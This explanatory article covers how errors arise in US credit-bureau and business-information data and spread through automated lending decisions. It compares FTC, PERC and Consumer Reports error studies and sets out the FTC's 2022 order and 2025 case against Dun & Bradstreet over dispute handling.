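# Errors in credit-bureau and business data, and how automated decisions spread them

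## How do credit bureaus and business-information providers feed automated decisions?

A credit bureau is a company that collects records of people's borrowing and sells reports on them. US law calls such a company a consumer reporting agency. Three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, dominate the American market. Business-information providers, such as Dun & Bradstreet, sell reports, ratings and identifying data about companies. Lenders, landlords, insurers and employers buy these products to judge people and firms they have often never dealt with, and software now does much of the judging.

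Credit bureaus began in the late 1800s as little more than lists of people who had not repaid local merchants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, describes the system that developed from them in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012). In the early 1970s, the industry had more than 2,250 firms, most of them local or regional. Computer databases, nationwide card issuers and automated lending then favoured companies with national coverage, and many local bureaus sold their records to those companies. The paper's counts date from around 2011, so they show the system's general scale but not its current size.

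### One late payment, from the ledger to the score

If a credit-card payment is due on 1 March and the borrower has still not made it on 1 April, the card issuer's ledger shows the account as more than 30 days past due. US law calls the issuer a furnisher, meaning a lender, debt collector or other body that supplies records to a bureau. Furnishing is voluntary, and the CFPB gives two main reasons why lenders do it: each lender gains from a shared pool of data only if its competitors contribute too, and borrowers are more likely to pay when they know that the lender may report a missed payment to the bureaus.

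Once a month the issuer sends the bureaus a batch file covering its active accounts, usually in a standard format called Metro 2. Each account has a record with the borrower's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, followed by details such as the type of account and the credit limit. The issuer reports the late payment as a status, "30 to 59 days past due", with the date the account first fell behind and up to 24 months of payment history. The format has no field for the interest rate, and credit reports don't include the borrower's income or assets.

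The bureau then screens the file with software that looks for blank fields and conflicting entries, such as a new balance on an account that the lender had reported as closed. Bureaus often reject a file, and the furnisher usually fixes and resends it. But this screening catches only entries that look odd. The CFPB found that the bureaus generally relied on furnishers to report correctly, and did not ask borrowers whether a balance was right or inspect furnishers' record-keeping. If the borrower had paid on time but the issuer had credited the money to someone else's account, the false late payment would look the same as a true one.

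To match the record to a person, the bureau's software then compares the name, address and other identifiers in it with those the bureau already holds, and adds the entry to the credit file of the person who fits best. The entry for one account is called a tradeline. The file contains everything the bureau holds on the person: identifying details, tradelines, debts in collection, public records such as bankruptcies, and a log of the companies that have asked for the file. In 2012, each of the three bureaus kept files on more than 200 million adults and received updates on over 1.3 billion tradelines a month from about 10,000 furnishers. The average file held 13 past and current credit obligations. A late payment can typically stay on the reports drawn from the file for up to seven years.

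When the borrower applies for a loan, the lender's system requests a credit report, the extract of the borrower's file that the bureau sells. The report often comes with attributes and a score. An attribute is a number computed from the file, such as the months since the last late payment or the share of available credit in use. A scoring model turns attributes into a single figure, and the most common models rank people by how likely they are to fall 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. FICO, the Fair Isaac Corporation, supplies the most widely used models, and its scores generally run from 300 to 850. In a hypothetical example that the CFPB reprinted, a 30-day delinquency on a bank card took 90 to 110 points off a FICO score of 780 but only 60 to 80 points off a score of 680. The real drop depends on the rest of the file.

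Errors can also enter at this last step. In its *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, the CFPB found that a coding error had led the company to send lenders inaccurate scores and attributes. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### Who pays, and who else buys

The lender pays the bureau for the report, pays extra for the score, and chooses the scoring model. The three bureaus earned about $4 billion in the United States in 2011, including from marketing lists and analytical services. They sell credit monitoring to the public, but the people in their files are mostly not their customers, and a borrower who distrusts one bureau cannot move their file to another.

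Most furnishers are also large buyers of reports, and in 2012 the ten largest supplied about 57% of all tradelines. A bureau that presses a big bank about the quality of its data is therefore likely to be pressing a customer. Lenders still have a reason to care about accuracy, because a wrong report may lead them to turn away a good borrower or take on a bad one. But a lender spreads such losses over thousands of loans, so an error matters less to it than to the borrower, who has only one application.

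Many organisations besides lenders buy credit reports. The CFPB lists landlords, banks deciding whether to open a checking account and, where state law allows, insurers setting car and home premiums. Employers may buy a modified report, without a birth date or score, if the applicant authorises it. Almost 60% of employers used credit reports for at least some jobs, according to a Society for Human Resource Management survey of its members that the CFPB cited in 2012. The CFPB has since named phone companies, casinos, debt collectors and volunteer organisations among the less obvious users of personal financial data. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, pointed out to the CFPB that government benefits can also depend on such reports (NCLC, 2025).

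Some of these buyers go to specialists instead of the big three. The specialists keep records such as tenancies, bounced checks and insurance claims. Arrests and convictions, for example, generally do not appear in credit reports, but background-check firms include them in the reports they sell to employers. In an August 2025 Federal Register notice, the CFPB counts resellers, companies that analyse reports and "specialty" agencies as parts of the same market.

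Data about people also feed decisions about firms. A card issuer may approve a small-business card based on the owner's personal credit history, so an error in the owner's file can keep the business from getting credit even if all its commercial records are right.

### Automated underwriting and Desktop Underwriter

Automated underwriting software approves, refuses or prices applications from data, with little or no human review. It depends on bureaus to deliver reports and scores instantly and in standard formats, which lets a car dealer or department store offer credit on the spot.

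Desktop Underwriter (DU) is a well-known mortgage system owned by Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders. DU assesses whether a loan meets Fannie Mae's requirements. The lender still makes the loan, but DU's assessment matters if the lender hopes to sell the loan to Fannie Mae.

The lender first orders a report that merges the applicant's files from three bureaus. Fannie Mae's *Requirements for Credit Reports* (2025) specifies what the report must show for each debt, including the unpaid balance, the required payment and the payment history. Late payments appear as counts, preferably in the form "0 x 30, 0 x 60, 0 x 90 days", so the missed card payment changes the first zero to a one. The report must also support "trended" data, which show month by month what the borrower owed and paid.

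According to *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025), DU then considers how late any payments in that history were, how long ago they happened, and how many accounts and what types they involved. A 30-day late payment from the past three months indicates more risk than one from several years ago. DU combines the credit history with facts about the loan and the borrower's finances, such as the down payment, the savings left after closing and the debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes to debts). A large down payment can offset other risks, so one late payment does not necessarily prevent approval. DU then gives the lender a recommendation, such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer with Caution".

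The credit score plays a smaller part in this than many borrowers would expect. Scores were the main measure of creditworthiness when Fannie Mae introduced DU in 1995. Fannie Mae says in *There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores* (2026) that it replaced them in 2000 with a model built on the performance of its own loans. DU still required a minimum score of 620 until *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the requirement for new DU applications from 16 November 2025. In *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, Fannie Mae said it expected the change to have a negligible effect on the number of approvals. Loans sold to the company must still carry a score, and it still uses scores as a basis for pricing. The late payment therefore affects DU's recommendation through the detailed credit history and the cost of the loan through the score.

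Fannie Mae makes the lender responsible for the accuracy of the credit data used by Desktop Underwriter (DU), its automated underwriting system. Under its guidance in *Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015), if documents prove a serious error, the underwriter should have the bureau correct the data and then run the application through DU again. If there is no time for that, the lender may underwrite the loan manually. Both remedies depend on a person noticing the error.

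### What counts as an error

Under the CFPB's rules for furnishers, in *§ 1022.41 Definitions*, information is accurate if it correctly reflects the terms of the account and who is liable for it, correctly reflects how the person has behaved on the account, and identifies the right person. A separate requirement, "integrity", covers information that is accurate in this sense but could still mislead. The furnisher's own records must support what it reports, and the furnisher must include certain facts whose absence would make the report misleading. The accompanying guidelines, *Appendix E to Part 1022*, name the credit limit as one such fact and also warn against duplicate reporting and out-of-date entries.

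Six kinds of error follow from these rules and from the CFPB's account of the system. Each can make the subject of the file look worse or better than they are.

| Kind of error | An example that hurts | An example that flatters |
|---|---|---|
| False | The lender records an on-time payment as late | The lender records a missed payment as made |
| Out of date | A debt still appears as unpaid after the borrower has cleared it | An account still appears as current after the borrower has fallen behind |
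| Incomplete | A loan that the borrower repaid on time never reaches the file | A large debt never reaches the file |
| Duplicated | One unpaid debt appears twice, under the original lender and under the company that bought it | One well-managed card appears twice and makes a thin record look fuller |
| Attached to the wrong person | A father's default lands in the file of a son with the same name | The father's own file, now missing the default, looks clean |
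| Accurate in each part but misleading | The balance is right but the credit limit is missing, so a lightly used card may look full | The entry correctly shows a closed account with nothing owing, but omits that the lender settled for less than the full debt |

A mixed file is one that contains another person's records. As the example of the father and son shows, a single misplaced entry can make one person's file look worse than it should and another's look better.

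It is not always clear what counts as an error. A gap in a file may break no rule, since lenders are not required to report. Re-aging is a worse kind of out-of-date entry, in which a furnisher gives an old delinquency a later start date and so keeps it on the report longer than normal. Some complaints concern records that are correct. For example, people may believe that paying off a debt in collection erases the collection from their report, but it does not. Not every real error matters to a decision, either. A misspelled maiden name is unlikely to change a score, whereas a false record of a severe delinquency can lead to a refusal.

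DU's rules cover errors that could hurt or help an applicant. The system is designed to ignore duplicates created when three bureaus' reports are merged, so a single bankruptcy that appears three times should count once. In *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019), Fannie Mae acknowledges that a small number of reports include accounts marked as possibly belonging to someone other than the applicant. DU still counts those accounts when it assesses credit risk. The same guidance describes a case in which the printed report shows a foreclosure, but a fault in reporting or data transfer keeps it out of DU's analysis. The lender must then make sure that the foreclosure counts.

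Some errors that make a person look more creditworthy are deliberate. The CFPB describes sham credit-repair companies that posed as furnishers and reported invented, perfectly paid accounts to raise their clients' scores. More often, the error is an unreported debt and involves no fraud. In both cases the lender bears any loss first, and the person in the file has little reason to complain. Counts of complaints and disputes will therefore tend to miss these errors more often than errors that hurt the person.

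### What the law requires

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970, requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in its reports on individuals (*§ 1681e. Compliance procedures*). *Responsibilities of furnishers of information to consumer reporting agencies* bars a furnisher from reporting information it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate. According to a notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), this general ban does not apply to a furnisher that clearly gives consumers an address for reporting mistakes. People may dispute an error with both the bureau and the furnisher. The Act does not extend these protections to firms, because its *Definitions; rules of construction* limit the word "consumer" to an individual.

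## How often are reports on people wrong?

Published error rates for American credit reports range from 0.24% to 79%. The low figure comes from a 1992 study by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which the bureaus' trade association commissioned. Of the people in the study, all of whom lenders had turned down, 8% asked for their report, and 3% of those who asked got the refusal reversed, which gives 0.24%. This method misses errors affecting anyone who never asked for a report. The high figure comes from the US Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy group, which asked people in 2004 to check their own reports and counted mistakes of any kind, so a misspelt street name counted as much as a false default.

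Both studies appear in the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), alongside a much better one that the agency ran itself. In that study, about one person in five had at least one report changed after a dispute, and about one in 20 moved into a better risk category as a result.

### The FTC's 2012 study

Congress ordered the study in 2003, and the main difficulty was finding a representative sample. Two pilots had attracted too many people with high credit scores, who answer such invitations more readily and tend to have fewer errors. For the main study, FTC staff started from a random sample of about 175,000 people in the three bureaus' databases. They sent extra invitations to people with low scores and offered them $75 to take part, compared with $25 for people with high scores. Only 3.9% of those who received an invitation completed the study. The 1,001 participants in the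 final sample closely matched the national distribution of scores, though they had more schooling than the general public.

Each participant reviewed their credit reports by phone with a trained helper, usually one report from each of the three bureaus. An alleged error counted as "potentially material" if it involved the kind of information used to calculate credit scores, such as a late payment, a debt in collection or an account that belonged to someone else. A wrong former address did not count. The helper drafted the dispute letters without mentioning the study, and the participant signed and posted them.

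At least eight weeks later, the helper obtained new reports to see what the bureaus had changed. FICO applied those changes to a saved copy of each original report and rescored it, so that ordinary shifts in balances during those weeks could not affect the result.

| Outcome | People, out of 1,001 | Reports, out of 2,968 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possible material error | 262 (26%) | 572 (19%) |
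| Got at least one change | 206 (21%) | 399 (13%) |
| Got a change on every disputed item | 97 (10%) | 229 (8%) |
| Had a different score afterwards | 129 (13%) | 211 (7%) |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 (5%) | 65 (2%) |

The 26% is a rate of alleged errors, and some of the allegations may be wrong because people forget old accounts or fail to recognise a lender's name. The helpers cleared up some of these misunderstandings but could not check the lenders' records.

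The FTC calls the 21% "confirmed" errors, but the procedure doesn't support so strong a word, because the researchers could see only that a bureau had changed something after a dispute. The agency also gives a stricter count of 10%, which includes only participants whose bureaus acted on everything they disputed, and presents the confirmed rate as a range from 10% to 21%.

The 13% had errors that affected a score, but for more than half of these people, the largest change on any report was under 20 points. A few scores went down, while 27 participants gained more than 50 points on at least one report.

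The 5% figure counts people who crossed one of FICO's thresholds for car loans on at least one report. Crossing a threshold can greatly change the interest rate a borrower is offered. In May 2012, FICO's published rates for a five-year car loan ranged from about 3.7% for the top tier to 17.3% for scores of 500 to 589. But no one in the study applied for a loan, so the figure doesn't show how many people lenders refused or overcharged. It also depends on where the thresholds lie, and falls to 3.7% with the broader score bands that the CFPB had used in another study. Because the study had only 1,001 participants, chance alone could move the 5.2% by about 1.4 percentage points either way.

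Lenders often look at all three scores, which can reduce the effect of an error that appears on only one report. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, note that 4.1% of the FTC's participants had a score change of 30 points or more on at least one report, but only 1.6% had an average change that large across their three reports.

The FTC and the credit bureaus' trade association drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. The FTC said in its press release that one in five consumers had an error on at least one report and that 5% had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance. The trade association responded with a release titled *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* (PR Newswire). Slides on the Utah legislature's website contain a stronger claim, that *97.8% of all credit reports are materially accurate*,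 which comes from subtracting the 2.2% of reports that changed tier from 100%. The subtraction doesn't support that claim, because the 97.8% includes reports with errors that moved the score within a tier, that the participant never noticed, that the bureau refused to change or that made the person look better.

### Who has the errors

Errors tend to be more common in the reports of people with low scores, partly because an error can lower a score. The FTC also found that about 22% of black participants had a change that affected a score, compared with 11% of white participants. The association between race and errors remained after the agency's economists controlled for age, education, income and credit score. However, they warned that the sample was small and that the study was not designed to test for such links.

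Their suggested explanation is that non-white participants had more debts in collection on their reports, an average of 2.6 against 0.7, and so had more entries that could be wrong. This is plausible but partly circular, because false collection entries themselves add to the number of collections on a report. Participants disputed 502 collection entries, 413 of them on the grounds that the debt belonged to someone else.

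### Why an industry-funded study found fewer

A year before the FTC reported, Turner, Varghese and Walker (2011) published *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports* for the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a research organisation in North Carolina. Their results were far more reassuring than the FTC's. They found that only 0.51% of reports moved to a better risk tier after a dispute, and concluded that credit report data were of high quality. The study was funded by the Consumer Data Industry Association, the bureaus' trade association, which under an earlier name had also commissioned Andersen.

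The funding is a reason to look closely at the design, which broadly resembled the FTC's. PERC's 2,338 participants checked 3,876 reports, disputed what they thought was wrong and had the changed reports rescored. But PERC recruited from a market-research firm's panel and aimed to match the census population, not the national spread of credit scores. As a result, 53% of its participants had scores above 800 on the VantageScore scale, which then ran from 500 to 999, compared with about 42% nationally. Participants also worked alone, with a written guide, and most saw a report from only one bureau.

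The two groups suspected errors at fairly similar rates. PERC's participants questioned something on 19% of reports, including trivial details such as old addresses, and the nearest figure for the FTC study is 24%. The groups differed more in how often they filed disputes. About two-thirds of the PERC participants who found a possible error confirmed that they had disputed it. In the FTC study, where the helper had already written the dispute letter, 91% confirmed that they had posted it.

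In their 2013 comparison, Turner and colleagues estimated what PERC would have found if the people who did not file disputes had got the same results as those who did.

| Share of reports examined | FTC | PERC, as published | PERC, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rose at all | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Score rose by 25 points or more | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

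The adjustment closes most of the gap, but it probably goes too far. When PERC asked people why they did not plan to dispute, 61% said the error was too minor or they were not sure it was an error. Disputes from these people would presumably have changed fewer scores. The studies also used different scoring models and different tiers, so an exact match was unlikely. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the difference came from who took part and how much help they had, and that PERC's published figures are too low.

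### People, reports and entries

In the same FTC data, 5.2% of people had at least one bad report, but only 2.2% of reports were bad. The rates differ because a person with one bad report out of three counts fully in the first and only as a third in the second. Headlines often put the two side by side as if they measured the same thing. Both figures are correct, but a borrower who wants to know their own chances needs the rate per person, since a lender may draw any of the three reports.

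PERC also published a rate per entry, which is much lower still. Participants disputed 435 of 81,238 entries, or 0.54%. Even when the rate per entry is low, the chance that a file contains an error rises quickly as the file grows. Suppose that ten lenders each have a wrong record for 1% of their customers, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that a customer of all ten has at least one wrong entry is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A bureau's error rate per file can therefore rise as it collects more records, even if every lender is as careful as before.

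The mistakes do not seem to be independent. PERC's reports held about 21 entries each, and about half a percent of entries were disputed. If those disputes had been scattered at random, about 11% of reports would have had at least one. Only 5.4% did, and those reports had about two disputed entries each. Disputes, and probably errors, are therefore concentrated in the files of a small group of people.

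### Surveys of volunteers

Consumer Reports, an American consumer advocacy organisation, got higher figures from surveys of volunteers who checked their own reports. In the first survey, in 2021, 34% found an error. In the 2024 survey, 44% of those who managed to get a report found at least one. About 34% found a mistake in personal information, such as a misspelt name or an unfamiliar address, and 27% found a serious error, one that concerned a debt. Most of the people who reported debt errors named an account or a collection they did not recognise.

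Nobody checked these answers against a lender's records or followed the disputes to see what changed, so they are best compared with the allegations in the FTC study. The rates are similar, with 27% of the volunteers alleging an error about a debt and 26% of the FTC's participants alleging a material one. The match may be partly luck. Only about a fifth of the volunteers had reports from all three bureaus, which would have limited the errors they could find, but people who already suspect a mistake have more reason to answer such a survey.

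The sample was unusual in other ways. Consumer Reports recruited through social media, its own network of volunteers and text messages from WorkMoney, a non-profit that aims to lower living costs. More than a third of the 4,308 respondents had household incomes under $20,000. WorkMoney joined the project for the 2024 round, so the rise from 34% to 44% may reflect a change in who volunteered and is weak evidence that reports got worse.

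Consumer Reports' own polling shows how much the method matters. In October 2023, the organization surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,087 adults, and only 11% of those who had ever checked their credit report recalled spotting an error. That survey avoids self-selection but relies on memory, perhaps of a quick look years earlier, whereas the volunteers had recently read their reports and had a list of things to look for.

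### How old the best figures are

The FTC sought bids for its fieldwork in January 2010, so its results describe credit files from more than a decade ago. For its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), the last in the series ordered by Congress, the FTC followed up with some of the same participants instead of drawing a new sample. In 2024, Consumer Reports was still citing the 2012 study for the share of people who had an error changed after disputing it.

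Since then, the bureaus have removed paid medical debts, medical debts less than a year old and medical collections under $500. That should have cut one source of error, because collections made up about a third of the items that the FTC's participants disputed. Complaints to the CFPB about errors have risen steeply, but the number of complaints doesn't measure the error rate. The 2012 percentages indicate the rough scale of the problem but can't be taken as today's rate.

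### Does a change prove an error?

Both the FTC and PERC treated a change after a dispute as the sign of an error. This shortcut is reasonable, but it can overcount or undercount errors.

A bureau may delete a true entry. The law generally gives it 30 days to check a dispute, and if the furnisher does not confirm the entry in time, the bureau must remove or change it. According to Turner and colleagues, some furnishers simply alter whatever a customer disputes. A deletion can also remove more than the mistake. If someone complains that a card balance should be $0 and not $200, the bureau may delete the whole account instead of correcting the balance.

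A bureau may also keep a false entry. Turner and colleagues note that other furnishers trust their own records over the customer's bank statements. In the FTC study, 165 of the 262 people who disputed something still had at least one disputed item on a report at the end. If the bureaus had accepted every allegation, scores would have risen on 11.6% of all reports instead of 6.6%. But when the FTC later interviewed 121 people with unresolved disputes, 37 accepted that the record had been right.

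The clearest sign that dispute outcomes are a rough measure of error is that bureaus sometimes reached different outcomes on the same item. Outcomes differed for 23% of the items that participants disputed with two bureaus and 31% of those they disputed with three. In most of these cases, at least one bureau must have deleted something true or kept something false.

A larger gap in the evidence concerns errors that raise a person's score, which few people dispute. The FTC's helpers warned participants that some corrections could lower their scores, and scores fell for only 16 of the 2,968 reports. The FTC describes this number as almost certainly a lower bound on errors that raise scores. PERC's participants had no helper to warn them, and scores fell for about 17% of the reports they disputed, compared with 3% of disputed reports in the FTC study. The FTC suspects that some of these drops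 came from deleting old accounts, which shortens a credit history, so not every drop means that an error had been raising the score. Still, the difference between the studies suggests that the number of score-raising errors a study finds depends heavily on what its participants know about scoring.

The FTC study also could not count the harmful errors that occur when a bureau sends a lender the wrong person's report. Participants checked the reports that the bureaus drew for them, and an applicant may never see the report that a lender received.

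### Criminal background checks

Researchers can look for errors in both directions if they compare a report with an outside record instead of relying on the person to object. *The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compared the official state criminal records of 101 people with two private background checks on each person, one from a federally regulated company and one from an unregulated service.

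Of the 101 people in the sample, 60% had at least one false positive on the regulated checks, meaning an entry that the official record did not support, and 50% had at least one on the unregulated checks. With so few people, this gap is weak evidence about which kind of check is worse in general. False negatives, where a check missed something in the official record, were more common, with about 90% of the people having at least one on each kind of check.

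These rates do not apply to job applicants in general. A check can only miss a record that exists, so at least nine in ten people in the study must have had a record, and a background-check company has more chances to make a mistake about someone with several cases. The comparison also assumes that the state's record is correct, although courts and police make errors too. Even so, the false negatives are errors that the credit studies could barely detect. An employer who relies on such a check could reject one applicant over a charge that the official record does not support and hire another without learning of their recorded conviction.

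## How accurate are commercial data about businesses, and how can a firm correct them?

No known study has tested business credit reports the way the FTC tested consumer reports, so the best available evidence is indirect. Economists at the Federal Reserve compared a research database based on Dun & Bradstreet's records with government statistics, and found that many of the database's figures on small firms are estimates. The FTC investigated how Dun & Bradstreet treated firms that complained about their reports. It alleged that these firms often had no reliable way to get an error fixed, and that the company used their complaints to sell them a subscription.

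### What a business credit report holds

Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had information on more than 550 million organisations at the end of 2023, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment and Other Relief* (2025). D&B uses a nine-digit D-U-N-S number to identify each organisation and link it to its file. More than 240 companies, schools and government bodies require firms to have a D-U-N-S number.

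According to a 2022 FTC complaint, a Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) report on a firm gives its name, address and principals, any court judgments or liens against it, its payment history, and scores that D&B computes. The payment history is vaguer than the tradelines in a consumer file. It doesn't name the supplier that reported a payment or give the exact amount and date, so a firm that sees a late payment may not be able to tell which invoice it refers to.

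Suppliers and other creditors that provide payment data about a firm are called trade references. According to the FTC, only about 3,000 to 5,000 companies send D&B this data automatically at any one time, out of tens of millions of American businesses. A builder could therefore pay the local timber yard on time for years without those payments appearing in its file. D&B can calculate its PAYDEX score, which rates how promptly a firm pays, from as few as three payment records, so a single wrong entry can make up a third of the records behind a score.

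*An Assessment of the National Establishment Time Series (NETS) Database* (Barnatchez, Crane and Decker, 2017) explains that D&B gathers other facts from state company registries, court records, the Yellow Pages and phone calls to firms. Firms have no legal duty to answer or to tell the truth. The economists point out that D&B has a strong profit motive to get its data right, and that a firm's access to credit may depend on what it tells D&B. But a firm that wants credit has as much reason to make itself look good as to answer truthfully.

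D&B also opens many files on its own initiative, so a firm may have one without knowing it. The FTC alleged that some firms had several D-U-N-S numbers, each with a separate file containing different information. A lender that buys one of the reports sees only part of the firm's history, which is the opposite of the problem with a mixed file.

### How many of the figures are estimates

Walls & Associates builds the National Establishment Time Series (NETS), a database for researchers, from yearly snapshots of D&B's records. NETS lists the headcount, sales, industry and location of each establishment (roughly, each site where a firm operates). It also marks which numbers came from the firm and which are estimates, so researchers can count the estimates.

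Crane and Decker did so for 2014, the last year in their data, in *Research with Private Sector Business Microdata* (2020). The table combines their results with figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Business Dynamics in the National Establishment Time Series (NETS)* (2019).

| Group, 2014 | Share without an exact reported headcount |
|---|---|
| Establishments with fewer than 5 employees | More than two-thirds |
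| Establishments with 5 to 9 employees | More than one-third |
| Establishments with 10 to 19 employees | More than 15% |
| Establishments with 20 to 999 employees | About 10% |
| Establishments with 1,000 or more employees | About 15% |
| Firms in their first two years | About 90% |

These shares include cases where the firm gave a range and the database recorded the lowest number in it. Even the numbers marked as exact are often rounded. In 2000, the database labeled the headcounts of 88% of Walmart's establishments as actual, but an implausibly large share of those headcounts ended in 0 or 5.

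Estimates may be close to the truth, but they tend to miss what is unusual about a firm. Walls & Associates bases its estimates partly on an establishment's past figures and its industry, so a shop that has just laid off half its staff could still be listed at close to its old size. In 2014, one firm in ten had gone seven or more years in a row without a fully reported headcount.

About 80% of the sales figures for small firms and 95% of those for large firms were estimates. These percentages are weaker evidence about D&B, because Walls & Associates made almost all of the estimates itself. D&B may also know a large listed company's total sales exactly, even though the database contains only estimates of how that total divides among the company's hundreds of sites.

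### Comparisons with official statistics

After leaving out some kinds of establishment, Barnatchez and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between the database's county employment totals and the Census Bureau's. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know where jobs are, but less so for a lender looking at a single firm, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a county total. Almost any count of jobs would also show more in Los Angeles than in a rural county. The match was worst for establishments with fewer than ten employees, which the database heavily over-represents.

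Changes over time are harder to measure accurately. In a 2005 study of California that Crane and Decker describe, Neumark, Zhang and Wall compared job growth by county and industry in the database with official figures. The correlation was 0.53 for one-year growth and 0.86 for three-year growth. The database's national figures also did not show the shale oil and gas boom, the construction slump after 2007 or the steep fall in manufacturing jobs after 2000, although differences in how the sources label industries may explain some of this.

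The test closest to checking a report for errors covered software start-ups in Austin, Texas. Echeverri-Carroll and Feldman tried to match about 3,500 firms in the database to the state's company registrations and succeeded for about 40%. Of the matched firms, only half had the same starting year in both sources, and for about three-quarters the two years were no more than two apart. Some matches may have failed because the database often lacks a firm's legal form and names vary, so an unmatched firm isn't necessarily fictitious. The differences in starting year matter more, because a lender wary of new firms could misjudge one whose file makes it look two years younger than it is.

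Some mismatches with official statistics come from differences in definitions and timing rather than errors. D&B may count owners, contractors and temporary workers as employees, and it collects headcounts throughout the year, while the Census Bureau counts people on the payroll in mid-March. A café with an owner and three employees could correctly be listed with four employees by D&B and three by the Census Bureau.

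### Why these tests only partly apply to credit reports

Crane and Decker say that their conclusions apply broadly to the D&B data behind the research database. That seems fair for headcounts, which mostly come from D&B's own inquiries. But a lender usually buys a current report, while the database is a yearly snapshot that Walls & Associates has cleaned and partly re-estimated. The figures are also more than a decade old. More importantly, the tests covered headcounts, sales and starting dates but not payment records, so they cannot show how often a business report contains a false late payment.

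Surveys of owners add little evidence about how accurate business credit reports are. Nav, which sells business-credit services, says the Wall Street Journal found that 25% of small-business owners who checked their reports found errors or omissions that put them in a riskier category. It is hard to give this number much weight without knowing how the newspaper chose the owners or whether anyone verified their answers. It also leaves out owners who never checked, and that group may be large. In a Nav survey that the US Chamber of Commerce cites, 72% of small-business owners did not know where to find information about their business credit score.

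### The 2022 complaint against Dun & Bradstreet

The FTC's complaint gives no error rate either, but it alleges that D&B's reports on small and mid-sized firms were wrong or incomplete "in many instances", sometimes about facts as basic as a firm's address. D&B settled without admitting the allegations, so no court ruled on them. In a statement in American Banker's *FTC settles with Dun & Bradstreet over business credit reporting errors*, the company said it had cooperated fully and was committed to acting with integrity and within the law.

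According to the FTC, when a firm disputed a payment record, D&B asked the supplier that had reported it to check again but gave the supplier no new information. A supplier that consulted the same ledger would probably give the same answer. D&B named the supplier only if the supplier allowed it, so the firm often could not raise the dispute with the supplier directly. If the supplier never replied, D&B deleted the record, but it restored the record if the supplier later sent it again. An error that the firm thought had been corrected could therefore reappear in its report months later.

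D&B's sales staff offered many of the firms that complained a product called CreditBuilder. Depending on the version, it cost $899 to $1,999 a year and let a firm submit four, twelve or unlimited trade references, which D&B was supposed to contact and add to the report. D&B also mailed firms letters warning that their scores had fallen and urging them to call. Its telemarketers falsely told some new firms that they needed the product before D&B could run a background check on them.

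The FTC alleged that D&B rejected more than half of the references that customers submitted, and that thousands of customers could not get a single one accepted. Some of the reasons had little to do with whether the firm had paid its bills:

- D&B automatically turned down any supplier that already sent it data, even if that supplier had never reported on the customer.
- It turned down companies on a "no-contact" list, which at times included well-known computer, telecommunications and shipping companies.
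- It turned down small suppliers whose own D&B files were incomplete, in the past over gaps as minor as a missing phone number.

D&B did not tell customers why it had rejected a reference, so some kept submitting the same one.

In two recorded calls attached to the complaint, representatives responded to an apparent error by promoting paid products. A man who ran a small drug-testing business had a $20,000 negative payment in his report that he knew nothing about. When he said his office used to get collection letters meant for a construction firm, apparently one with a similar name, the sales representative told him there was a very good chance that some of that firm's debts were in his file. She said he could dispute the entry for free, but also offered him a subscription for $800, about half the list price. Another representative phoned him and, when he said he wanted to contest the entry,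 told him that to improve his scores he would need to add more references through CreditBuilder, for a fee.

### What the order requires

The FCRA does not protect firms, so the FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair and deceptive practices, under a law that firms cannot enforce themselves. The resulting order, which the FTC finalized in April 2022, creates a dispute process much like the one consumers have.

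Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) must give firms free access to the information it reports about them, except for its own scores and analyses. If a firm disputes something, D&B must either delete it or reasonably reinvestigate it, considering whatever the firm submits. D&B must also delete payment records it cannot verify.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Check a disputed name, address or operating status | 7 business days, or 14 with an extension |
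| Check a disputed payment, judgment or lien | 14 business days, or 28 with an extension |
| Tell the firm the result | 5 business days after the check ends |
| Show the change in products that update daily | 4 business days after the check ends |

Disputes about a D-U-N-S number get an extra seven business days. Kuehn (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Dun & Bradstreet*, says these deadlines are shorter than the FCRA's. This is true of the basic periods, but a payment dispute with the full extension could take more than five weeks, longer than the 30 days a consumer bureau generally has.

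The order also requires D&B to have reasonable procedures to keep a removed payment record from returning to the file unless the supplier confirms that the record is complete and accurate. This helps when a supplier resends an old file without checking it. It helps less when the supplier wrongly believes its ledger is correct, because the supplier can simply confirm the record. D&B must identify that supplier if the firm asks, but still only as far as the supplier permits.

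A larger limitation is that the order binds only D&B and covers only its own records, not those of its affiliates and partners. A firm with an error at another provider must rely on that provider's policies. The European ruling involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned the rights of an individual rather than a firm. In a letter to the FTC about the settlement, the CFPB (2022) warned that errors in business reports can cause a small firm to lose financing, suppliers or customers, and that refunds for CreditBuilder alone might not deter future failures.

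### The $5.7 million settlement

In September 2025, the Justice Department filed a new complaint on the FTC's behalf, alleging that D&B had broken the 2022 order. The alleged violations concerned renewal prices, record-keeping and claims about products, not the new dispute rules. The complaint contains no figures on how disputes have turned out under those rules.

The 2022 order required D&B to tell existing customers what their subscriptions would cost before renewing them. D&B sent nearly 55,000 such notices. At least 8,542 overstated the list price, and 6,579 customers then overpaid by a total of $1.2 million. D&B also lost more than 106,000 call recordings that it should have kept.

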